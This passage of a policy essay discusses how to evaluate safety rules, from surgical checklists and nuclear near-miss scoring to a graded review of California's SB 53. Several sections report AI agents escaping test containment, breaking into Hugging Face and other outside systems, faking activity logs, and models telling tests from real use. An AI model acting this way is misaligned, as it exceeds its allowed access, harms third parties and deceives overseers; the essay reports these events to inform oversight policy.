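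*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported on a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world used it to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether the patient had received antibiotics. Deaths and complications fell sharply. The study had no control group, but health authorities adopted the checklist within weeks.

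From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but patients' outcomes barely improved.

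A Norwegian trial used a stronger design called a stepped wedge, described by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Groups within the two hospitals switched to the checklist one after another in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Haugen (2018) gives the results in a presentation.

| Study | Hospitals | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
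|---|---|---|---|
| WHO checklist, 2009 | 8 | 11.0 and 7.0 percent | 1.5 and 0.8 percent |
| Ontario, 2014 | 101 | 3.86 and 3.82 percent | 0.71 and 0.65 percent |
| Norway, 2015 | 2 | 19.9 and 12.4 percent | 1.6 and 1.0 percent |

The fall in deaths was not statistically significant in Ontario or Norway, but the checklist may still have saved lives. If it caused the whole fall in Ontario, it prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,000 patients operated on afterwards. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a slight increase, but not with the near-halving that the WHO study had led hospitals to expect.

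Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought the most likely explanation was that Ontario's surgical teams had "not actually used" the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* quotes his evidence from other countries. In a British study, teams completed the checklist before surgery in 55 percent of cases and after surgery in 9 percent. In a Dutch study, teams fully completed it in 39 percent of cases. Ontario's hospitals reported their own figures, often through a nurse in the operating room, and the ministry published the figures with the hospitals' names.

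Leape also thought three months was too short to see a benefit. That is less convincing, because Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

In a follow-up article, Urbach and colleagues argue that the early studies exaggerated the benefit of surgical checklists. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and North American hospitals had long required several items on the checklist. Staff may also work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Some studies counted only patients whose checklist was complete, which makes the checklist look more effective than it is, because teams are most likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients are also most likely to die.

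Both explanations are probably partly right. The Norwegian trial suggests that a checklist can prevent complications when hospitals introduce it carefully, although it involved only two hospitals. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. The WHO hospitals also started with twice Ontario's death rate, so they had more room to improve.

Ontario's surgical checklist policy produced nearly perfect compliance figures and little measurable benefit. Surgical results usually improve over time anyway, which should have made the policy look better than it was. Evaluating the policy doesn't require knowing whether teams ticked boxes without doing the checks or the checks added little. The ministry could have learned which explanation was right by sending observers into a random sample of operating rooms.

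### When harm moves to the comparison group

Comparison groups create a problem of their own if the rule affects them too. Suppose a law covers some AI developers but not others, and each group's agents work a million hours a year. Before the law, both groups have 8 incidents per million hours. Afterwards, the covered developers have 5 and the uncovered ones 7. The uncovered developers improved by 1 without the law, so an evaluator would conclude that the law removed 2:

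(8 − 5) − (8 − 7) = 2

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and that the law did not affect the uncovered group. Suppose that better models would have brought the rate down to 6 everywhere even without the law, and the law's only effect was to move one offender from a covered developer to an uncovered one.

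| Incidents per million hours | Covered developers | Uncovered developers | Total at equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| After, if there had been no law | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| After, with the law | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The evaluator found an effect of 2 even though the law prevented no incidents. The calculation counted the displaced incident twice, once as a fall at covered developers and once as a rise in the comparison group, which was supposed to show what would have happened without the law.

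The answer changes if exposure is unequal. Suppose covered developers account for 9 million hours and uncovered developers for 1 million, with the same rates as before. Without the law there would have been 60 incidents, and with it there are 52, so the law prevented 8. If the covered developers' 9 missing incidents had all moved to uncovered developers, the rate there would have risen to 15 per million hours. Displacement into a small sector is therefore easy to detect if someone counts incidents there.

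Spillovers can also hide a success. Suppose the law cut the rate at covered developers from 6 to 4, and the rate at uncovered developers fell from 6 to 4 as well because they copied the new safeguards. The calculation would give zero, although the law had removed a third of the harm in both groups.

One remedy is to find a comparison group that displaced activity can't reach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) did this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* to test whether customers punish companies for data breaches. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a US home improvement chain. Comparing it with its rival Lowe's would exaggerate the damage, because Lowe's would gain any customers that Home Depot lost. The researchers instead compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers of the second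 group had no nearby Lowe's to switch to.

Sales in the two groups changed similarly after the news broke. Hydari and colleagues infer that breach laws may be ineffective, because the laws are supposed to make companies improve security for fear of losing customers. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The sales estimate is so imprecise that it could have missed a 15 percent fall, although the estimate for visits is more precise and suggests a fall of at most 5 percent. The study also covers only one retailer, and the laws could still work by prompting consumers to protect themselves.

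An evaluator could separate harms that an offender can take to another model, such as fraud, from accidents, such as an agent's break-in during a developer's test. If fraud falls at covered developers and rises elsewhere, offenders have probably switched models. Such displacement is unlikely to explain a fall in accidents at covered developers if accidents stay level elsewhere.

### What causal studies of money laundering rules found

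The best causal studies of anti-money-laundering rules mostly concern side effects, like the study of trade and foreign investment described earlier.

In 2008, Colombia required its banks to adopt stricter controls against money laundering. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams compared municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking to those with little. Deposits fell in the trafficking areas, which suggests that the rules drove some dirty money out of the banks. The banks that had relied on those deposits then lent less elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from them invested and sold less. The criminals may have kept their money in cash or moved it into other businesses, so the fall in deposits doesn't show that they laundered less.

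*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) examines what happens when the FATF puts a country on its grey list. The number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent, while the number it sent didn't change. Some of the missing payments may have been criminal, but the data don't distinguish them from wages sent home or payments for exports. The data also don't show whether senders gave up or found a route that bypassed the banks.

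### Which designs suit AI laws

An evaluator could use variation in the state AI laws' thresholds, start dates and inspections, but each kind of variation is weaker than its counterpart in the studies above.

Evaluators can compare firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it, which should be similar apart from the law. This works well when hundreds of firms are near the cutoff, but only two or three developers may be close to the laws' $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is more promising, because one company can train models on both sides of it. Evaluators should check for a cluster of models just under that threshold, like the pollution readings in Gujarat that were just below the legal limit. Such a cluster would suggest that developers were avoiding the law.

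Staggered start dates do little to isolate the effect of these laws. The three states' framework duties begin a year apart, much like the breach laws, but they bind the same few companies, which run the same models everywhere. Romanosky and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem, since a firm that improved its security because of California's law also protected customers elsewhere. With AI models the spillover is nearly complete, so a comparison of states would find no effect even if the laws worked very well.

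Legislators could create a better comparison by staggering the start dates between companies. Illinois's audits will start for every large developer on the same day. If the state instead chose the order at random, the developers still waiting would show what happened without an audit, as the hospital groups did in Norway.

Inspecting firms at random times is the most practical option, even when there are few firms. With five large developers, an inspector who visits two chosen at random could have picked any of ten pairs. If inspections had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two inspected companies improved most. If the inspector instead visits all five in random order, one each quarter, there are 120 possible orders, and the chance that each company would improve just after its own visit, and not before, by luck is about 1 in 120.

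The inspector could also randomly choose which safeguards to inspect within a company, such as the filter against weapons requests, the isolation of test environments or the speed of response to alerts. This gives more comparisons, but staff preparing for one inspection may also improve the safeguards used for comparison. Disasters are too rare to serve as the outcome, so in either case it must be something common enough to measure every quarter.

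New models are the hardest obstacle to isolating the effect of the rules. For example, agents at one company might attempt four forbidden actions per thousand test runs before an inspector visits in March, and two per thousand in May, after the company releases a new model in April. The visit and the new model explain the drop equally well. The evaluator can separate them by running the old model again under the new safeguards. If its rate is also two, the safeguards improved, and if it is still four, the new model caused the drop. This works only if developers keep old models and test environments available, so a regulator would have to require that in advance.

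The EU is a likelier place than California for an experiment that assigns inspections by lottery, because inspections need legal powers and the EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces most likely to respond to a visit instead of those with the worst past records. An AI regulator could likewise assign some inspections by lottery and send the rest where they are likely to do the most good.

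Timing can mislead evaluators of future AI laws, just as accidents mislead those who study inspections. Legislators tend to act after a bad year. If California widens its law because of the agent break-ins of 2026, and 2027 is quieter, some of the improvement would probably have happened without the wider law, because companies had already been frightened into changing their practices or because 2026 was unusually bad.

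None of these designs can isolate the effect of a law that reached every large developer at once, as California's did. The best evidence for that is probably dated internal records. An evaluator could look for releases that a company delayed or tests that it added, and check whether staff cited the law as the reason in documents from that week. Such cases can't be turned into a percentage, and companies will selectively remember the flattering ones, but a few well-documented decisions would be better evidence of the law's effect than a downward trend.

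### Simulated regulators

In a simulation, an evaluator can run the same world with and without a rule and observe the counterfactual directly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, a benchmark maker, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make the monthly decisions of the companies, funders and regulator in one version, and fixed rules make them in the other.

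They used it to study whether benchmark makers should keep their questions and scoring weights secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few, so a regulator can't assume that secret tests are always better.

The simulation can't show how much a real rule would achieve. Its programmers assumed that spending on safety makes incidents less likely and that 7 percent of incidents are critical. If a simulated regulator pushes companies to spend more on safety and incidents fall, that result mostly follows from the first assumption. The simulation also has no criminals, so it can't show whether misuse would move elsewhere. Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict outcomes.

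A simpler simulation could help an evaluator choose a design before spending money on it. The evaluator would simulate a world in which inspections cut incidents by 20 percent and run the five-developer lottery in it 1,000 times. If the study detected the effect in only 150 of those runs, a real study that found nothing would be almost no evidence that inspections don't work, and the regulator would need to measure more often or track a more common outcome.

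## Judging protection against disasters that have not happened

The comparisons so far require events common enough to count. The state AI laws mainly target disasters that have never happened, so the count will probably be zero with or without a law.

### What three quiet years prove

Suppose disasters happen independently of one another at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't reject is therefore the one that solves

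e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading about an operation with no recorded complications.

After three years without a disaster, an evaluator can rule out only rates above one a year. The evaluator would need 30 years without a disaster to rule out rates above one a decade, and about 300 to rule out rates above one a century.

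A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that a safety law works. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent a year without the law, and an effective law would cut it to 1 percent. The chance of three years without a disaster is then 97 percent if the law is effective and 73 percent if it does nothing. An evaluator who initially thought both equally likely should be only 57 percent confident after those three years that the law is effective.

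Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Yet nine safe flights rule out only risks above about 28 percent per flight. (For so few trials the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3 ÷ n.)

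The upper limit is also a bad tool for comparing two periods, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it this way. If a state had no disasters in the ten years before its law or the two years after it, the limits would be 0.3 and 1.5 disasters a year. The second limit is five times higher only because the period is shorter, but the comparison would make the law look harmful.

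*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining a count of zero events with everything else known about the risk, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions when someone relies on it. For AI disasters, most of that other information has to come from less severe events.

### How many lesser incidents an evaluator needs

Lesser incidents are more common, but an evaluator still needs a fair number of them. Suppose a law halves the number of serious break-ins by AI agents. The evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an improvement that isn't there. With the same exposure in both periods, that takes about 36 expected incidents before the law and 18 after it. The general rule, which is an approximation, is

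√(incidents before) − √(incidents after) ≥ 1.76

To detect the effect of a law that prevents a fifth of serious incidents, an evaluator would need records of about 277 incidents before the law and 222 after. If there were nine serious incidents a year before the law, that would take about 31 years of records on each side, compared with four years on each side to detect a halving. The public incident databases can't make up for the shortage of records, because their counts depend so heavily on press coverage.

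Smaller incidents may be a poor guide to disasters. A filter that stops thousands of careless users may not stop an expert who could build a weapon. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how many incidents there were and how close each came to disaster.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored near misses since 1979, when it started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A precursor is an event that could have led to reactor core damage but didn't.

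Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains why the NRC was well placed to assess accident precursors. The law already required plants to report every departure from the terms of their licence and every failure of a safety function. NRC inspectors work permanently at each plant and would notice a missing report, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". No AI regulator has a similar system of reporting and inspection.

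NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Staff at a national laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, and discard about 85 percent of the reports. An analyst then checks whether a safety function actually failed and for how long. If the event still looks serious, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant to calculate the probability of each sequence of failures that could damage the core. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, gives other equipment a chance of failing, and allows for what the crew could have done to recover.

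Here is an invented case. A storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other generator works, but it had a 1 in 50 chance of failing. Had it failed, the crew would have had a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. The event scores

1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500

The NRC calls this score the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken but nothing went wrong during that time, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor at 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

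In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and operators had to cool it by other means. No core was damaged, so a count of damaged cores would leave out the fire, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the event had a 40 percent chance of leading to core damage.

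| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1970s | More than 30 |
| 1980s | 12 |
| 1990s | 3 |
| 2000s | 1 (Davis-Besse, 2002) |
| 2010 to mid-2024 | 0 |

These figures are good evidence that American reactors became safer, but weaker evidence of why. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because analysts kept changing the selection criteria and improving the models.

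One early comparison avoids much of that problem because analysts used the same process for both periods. They found 169 precursors in 1969–1979 and 58 in 1980–1981. The yearly number nearly doubled, partly because more reactors were running, but the estimated risk of severe core damage per reactor per year fell by a factor of 14, from 23 in 10,000 to 1.6 in 10,000. The NRC had ordered many changes after the Three Mile Island accident, and Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems and added protective features. The accident would probably have frightened operators into making some of these changes without the orders.

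According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and analysts identified ten precursors. The ten-year total of 74 precursors was the lowest since the programme began. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so each carried on average about 67 times as much risk as one of the others. An evaluator who only counted precursors would have missed this concentration of risk.

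The number of precursors would show no rising trend if oversight made no difference and nothing else changed, so the NRC is wrong to infer from the lack of one that its oversight remains effective. With about 37 precursors every five years, a halving of the rate could probably be detected, but a change of a fifth could not. Failures of backup diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, which equals the record, and there was still no statistically significant trend.

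### A worked example for AI

An AI regulator could define a precursor as an agent entering another organisation's live systems without human direction. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models, which implies there were less severe events. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

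Suppose there are ten serious precursors a year. Each has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching a critical system, such as a hospital's, and the response then fails 1 time in 20. The expected number of disasters a year is

10 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.01

or roughly a 1 percent chance each year.

| | Chance that the response fails | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 20 | 1 percent |
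| Better response | 1 in 50 | 0.4 percent |
| Failures share a cause | 1 in 5 | 4 percent |

The last row applies when whatever lets an agent reach a critical system also makes the response more likely to fail. An agent that can get into a hospital's network may also be able to fake its activity logs, as OpenAI's agents did. Or the hospital's security software may run on the same model as the agent and have the same blind spot. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now underlie applications in many sectors, so one fault can spread to all of them. A regulator that measured the response only in ordinary drills could report 1 percent when the true figure was 4 percent.

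Most of the inputs are easier to measure than the disaster. By the rule of three, 60 drills without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the response fails less than 1 time in 20, and 150 would show that it fails less than 1 time in 50. Showing that the failure rate had fallen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 50 would take about 460 drills before and 460 after. A developer could test an automatic shutdown that often, but not a night shift of engineers. The hardest input to measure is the chance that a precursor reaches a critical system. At ten precursors a year, only one would get that far every five years, so the regulator would have to estimate the chance from the systems the agents could have reached.

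An evaluator shouldn't use the cautious upper limit for every input when multiplying them together. If two independent inputs each have a 5 percent chance of being worse than their limits, the chance that both are is 1 in 400, so the product of the limits is far more pessimistic than either limit alone. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also cautions against this.

All these figures are less trustworthy than the NRC's. Engineers know what a reactor's parts do, but there is no agreed model of how an AI incident becomes a disaster, and a human attacker can look for the weakest step. Even the NRC, which identified 28 precursors for 1990, found another 53 potentially significant events that it couldn't practically analyse. AI scores would be most useful for ranking incidents and finding the step that most needs work.

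### Whether forecasts help

An evaluator who can't calculate the probability of a disaster can ask experts to estimate it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that putting numbers on speculation about AI destroying humanity makes it look like measurement.

If one expert says the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year and another says 1 percent, three years without a disaster give little evidence about who is right, so neither can build up a track record. But a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on protection against it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very low.

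Experts can build a track record by forecasting the precursors of disasters. Each January, a regulator could ask 20 experts how many times AI agents will break into outside systems that year, then compare their answers with the count in December. It could also ask for one forecast with a proposed rule and one without it, although it could check only the forecast that matched what happened to the rule. A good record on break-ins would be some reason to trust an expert's view of disasters, but not a strong one.

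The way a regulator asks experts to judge the likelihood of a disaster also matters. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) calls for greater use of structured methods. In one of these, the Delphi method, experts answer a series of questionnaires that gradually reveal where they agree.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* contains four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Both concern what AI will be able to do, so an evaluator would still have to judge how much harm would follow.

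Expert judgement also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning that AI operates with no clear way for people to regain control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, so the judgement wasn't strictly wrong, but Booth reports that observers called the event the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario.

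### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Some AI developers' frameworks now refer to safety cases. For a weak model, the argument can simply be that it can't help anyone build a weapon and so needs no special protection. In 2025 several developers could no longer rule out through testing that their new models could help novices build weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. They then had to argue that the safeguards would hold, which is harder to show because a determined user can keep trying.

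A safety case makes a developer write down what has to be true for the system to be safe. An invented case for OpenAI's hacking tests might have made these claims:

- The test environment keeps agents off the internet.
- If an agent gets out, monitoring software raises an alert.
- Staff who receive an alert stop the test.

The first claim had failed by late May, and the third failed on 27 June. Anyone with the document would have known, without estimating a probability, that the argument no longer held well before the attack in July.

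The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. They also found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and no method that gives robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harm. A regulator should therefore treat a safety case as a set of claims to try to disprove. It could hire an outside team to look for the weakest claim. It could also require the developer to state in advance which observations would make it withdraw the case and stop, because if the developer can't name any, its argument isn't testable.

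### Acting before the evidence exists

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, uses the same term and treats the disclosures that SB 53 requires as a way to ease the problem.

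People who want more evidence before regulation have influenced policy. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. A California Assembly committee paper also reports critics' worry that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors takes a more careful position, asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is highly committal. That is sensible, since a state can drop a reporting requirement more easily than it can undo a ban.

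Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and there is no data on disasters that have not happened. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who is calling for delay, but it doesn't show that critics of AI regulation are wrong. The paper's best argument is that postponing rules that produce information makes the information harder to get.

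The rule of three is also a reason not to wait for direct evidence about disasters. If the risk is 1 percent a year, a government that waits ten years runs about a 10 percent chance of disaster in the meantime. If no disaster happens, it still can't rule out a rate of 30 percent a year, so in practice it would have to wait for a disaster to get that evidence. Demanding evidence is much more reasonable for safeguards and precursors, where a few hundred tests or a few years of records can settle some questions.

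*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, takes a similar position. It counts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. Bommasani also led the 2024 article, so the two camps agree more than their slogans suggest, at least on disclosure and testing.

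People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about expensive rules. In the worked example, the better response cut the yearly risk by 0.6 percentage points, which saves an average of 0.3 lives a year if the disaster would kill 50 people and 600 if it would kill 100,000. Precursors may reveal how likely a disaster is, but they provide little evidence of how large it could be, and the case for an expensive rule may depend mostly on the size.

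A legislature can reduce the dispute by agreeing in advance on what would trigger the expensive rule, as some developers already do with "if-then" commitments in their frameworks. For example, it could require outside approval for internal agent tests if any agent enters a critical system, or if the response fails in more than 1 drill in 50. Inspectors would have to run the drills themselves, because a developer could otherwise avoid triggering the rule by running fewer or easier drills.

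## Rating a regime, with California's law as the example

A legislature deciding whether to renew, tighten or repeal an AI safety law needs to know whether the law reduced harm and how good the evidence is. A single grade mixes up these two questions, as the FATF's grades do when a country scores badly only because it kept poor records.

### Two grades for every line

The rating sheet below is invented. It has six lines, and the evaluator gives each line one grade for the result and another for the evidence.

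| Grade for the result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Good | The facts favour the law, with minor exceptions |
| Mixed | Some important facts favour the law and others count against it |
| Poor | The facts count against the law, with minor exceptions |
| Cannot be determined | The known facts fit a good result about as well as a poor one |

| Grade for the evidence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | People independent of the companies measured the result, and others could repeat the measurement |
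| Moderate | Independent people measured part of it |
| Weak | The facts come only from the companies, their critics or the press |
| None | Nobody has published relevant facts |

Companies and officials could take advantage of a rating of "cannot be determined". A company whose logs would earn it a poor grade does better by keeping them private. The evaluator should therefore name whoever holds the missing data and treat several years without evidence as a failure of the regime.

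The evaluator shouldn't average the grades, because good coverage would then make up for a missing count of harm. The overall answer on harm also can't be firmer than the grade for causal evidence allows.

### SB 53 after eleven months

These grades for California's SB 53 rely on facts that were public in early December 2026.

| Line | Question | Result | Evidence | What would change the result |
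|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the rules reach the dangerous activity, and do companies obey them? | Mixed | Weak | A state ruling on a disputed framework, or credible reports from employees |
| Harm data | Did serious incidents become rarer for the same amount of AI use? | Cannot be determined | Weak | Counts for 2025 and 2026 under one definition, with hours of use |
| Safeguard tests | Do the promised safeguards work? | Poor for containing test agents; cannot be determined for weapons filters | Moderate for containment; weak for filters | Unannounced drills and independent trials |
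| Causal evidence | Did the law change what companies did? | Cannot be determined | Weak | Dated company records that give the law as the reason for a decision |
| Cost | Is the extra cost reasonable for the benefit? | Cannot be determined | Weak | Accounts that separate the law's cost from other safety work |
| Displacement | Did harm stay away from models outside the rules? | Cannot be determined | None | Misuse counts for smaller developers and downloadable models |
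| **Overall** | **Did harm fall because of the law?** | **Cannot be determined** | **Weak** | **Better harm data and causal evidence together** |

SB 53 covers the leading developers and, in part, their internal use of models, where the worst known incidents of 2026 began. But the state says the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. The promises in a company's framework can also be hard to enforce.

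A dispute over OpenAI's framework showed this within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

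OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a high-risk model can also work alone for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that this model couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts. The Midas Project countered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

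OpenAI may well have meant all along what it said in February. But a company can hardly break a rule if it writes the rule, explains the ambiguous part on release day and then judges the model with its own tests. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Since then, no ruling on the dispute or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. Developers would learn from a reasoned decision, either way, how literally the state will read their promises.

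Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly committee chair, said in August that it is unclear whether anyone is complying with SB 53. Better evidence may come from whistleblowers inside the companies. The attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of their reports by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

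Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted mostly under laws other than SB 53. He opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, seeking civil penalties and changes to its business practices, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The unfair competition and nuisance laws he invokes both predate SB 53. The unfair competition law also bans unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. If it doesn't, an evaluator can't credit SB 53 with the suit.

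The harm data are no better, since the state's first summary of incidents is due in January and may not list any. Mission Local reports that Bauer-Kahan called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed.

Outside sources point to a bad year. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites press coverage of AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Other agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. No court has tested these claims. Many incidents came to light only because companies searched their logs after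 July, and nobody knows how many a similar search would have found in 2025.

Even a subpoena may not have produced a full list. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, the Office of Emergency Services is unlikely to know more, because it depends on what developers choose to report.

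Containment of test agents gets a poor grade because agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into other organisations' systems. The weakness may be common, since Johnson reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The incidents are not evidence about the filters that are supposed to block requests for help with weapons.

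Too much else happened in 2026 to isolate the law's effect. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers, and a new self-regulatory framework from President Trump that companies had begun to adopt. The EU also began enforcing its rules in August. If containment improves in 2027, the reason could be any of these or embarrassment over the Hugging Face breach.

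The February dispute does contain one small sign that the law had an effect, because OpenAI had to defend its framework's wording. Before 2026, the company could have answered its critics by pointing out that the framework was voluntary. In February, its spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

Nobody has measured displacement, although California legislators saw the risk. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. If he is right, a filter on a frontier model may delay a determined criminal by only a matter of months. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems.

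### What compliance costs and when it pays

No estimate of what SB 53 costs developers appears to exist. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart uses benchmarks from California's privacy rules and from federal rules under President Biden's order on AI to conclude that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy. In a later article, *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), he estimates that a different California bill, AB 1018, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

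Those figures came from four language models, so they are closer to informed guesses than measurements. AB 1018 also dealt with software that many ordinary businesses use to make consequential decisions. Applying the estimate to five frontier developers would give only $1 million to $3 million a year in total, which is probably far too low for companies that must assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

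The state's own costs are also uncertain. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis describes the cost of enforcing the whistleblower protections as "unknown but potentially significant".

OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company gave no figure, and most of that cost wouldn't count as a cost of SB 53 anyway, because OpenAI tightened its security after its own agents escaped.

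An evaluator who can't measure the benefit can still calculate how large it would have to be. Suppose a regime costs $50 million a year, or $10 million for each of five developers, and would prevent a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage. The regime breaks even when

yearly cost = cut in the yearly chance of disaster × loss from the disaster

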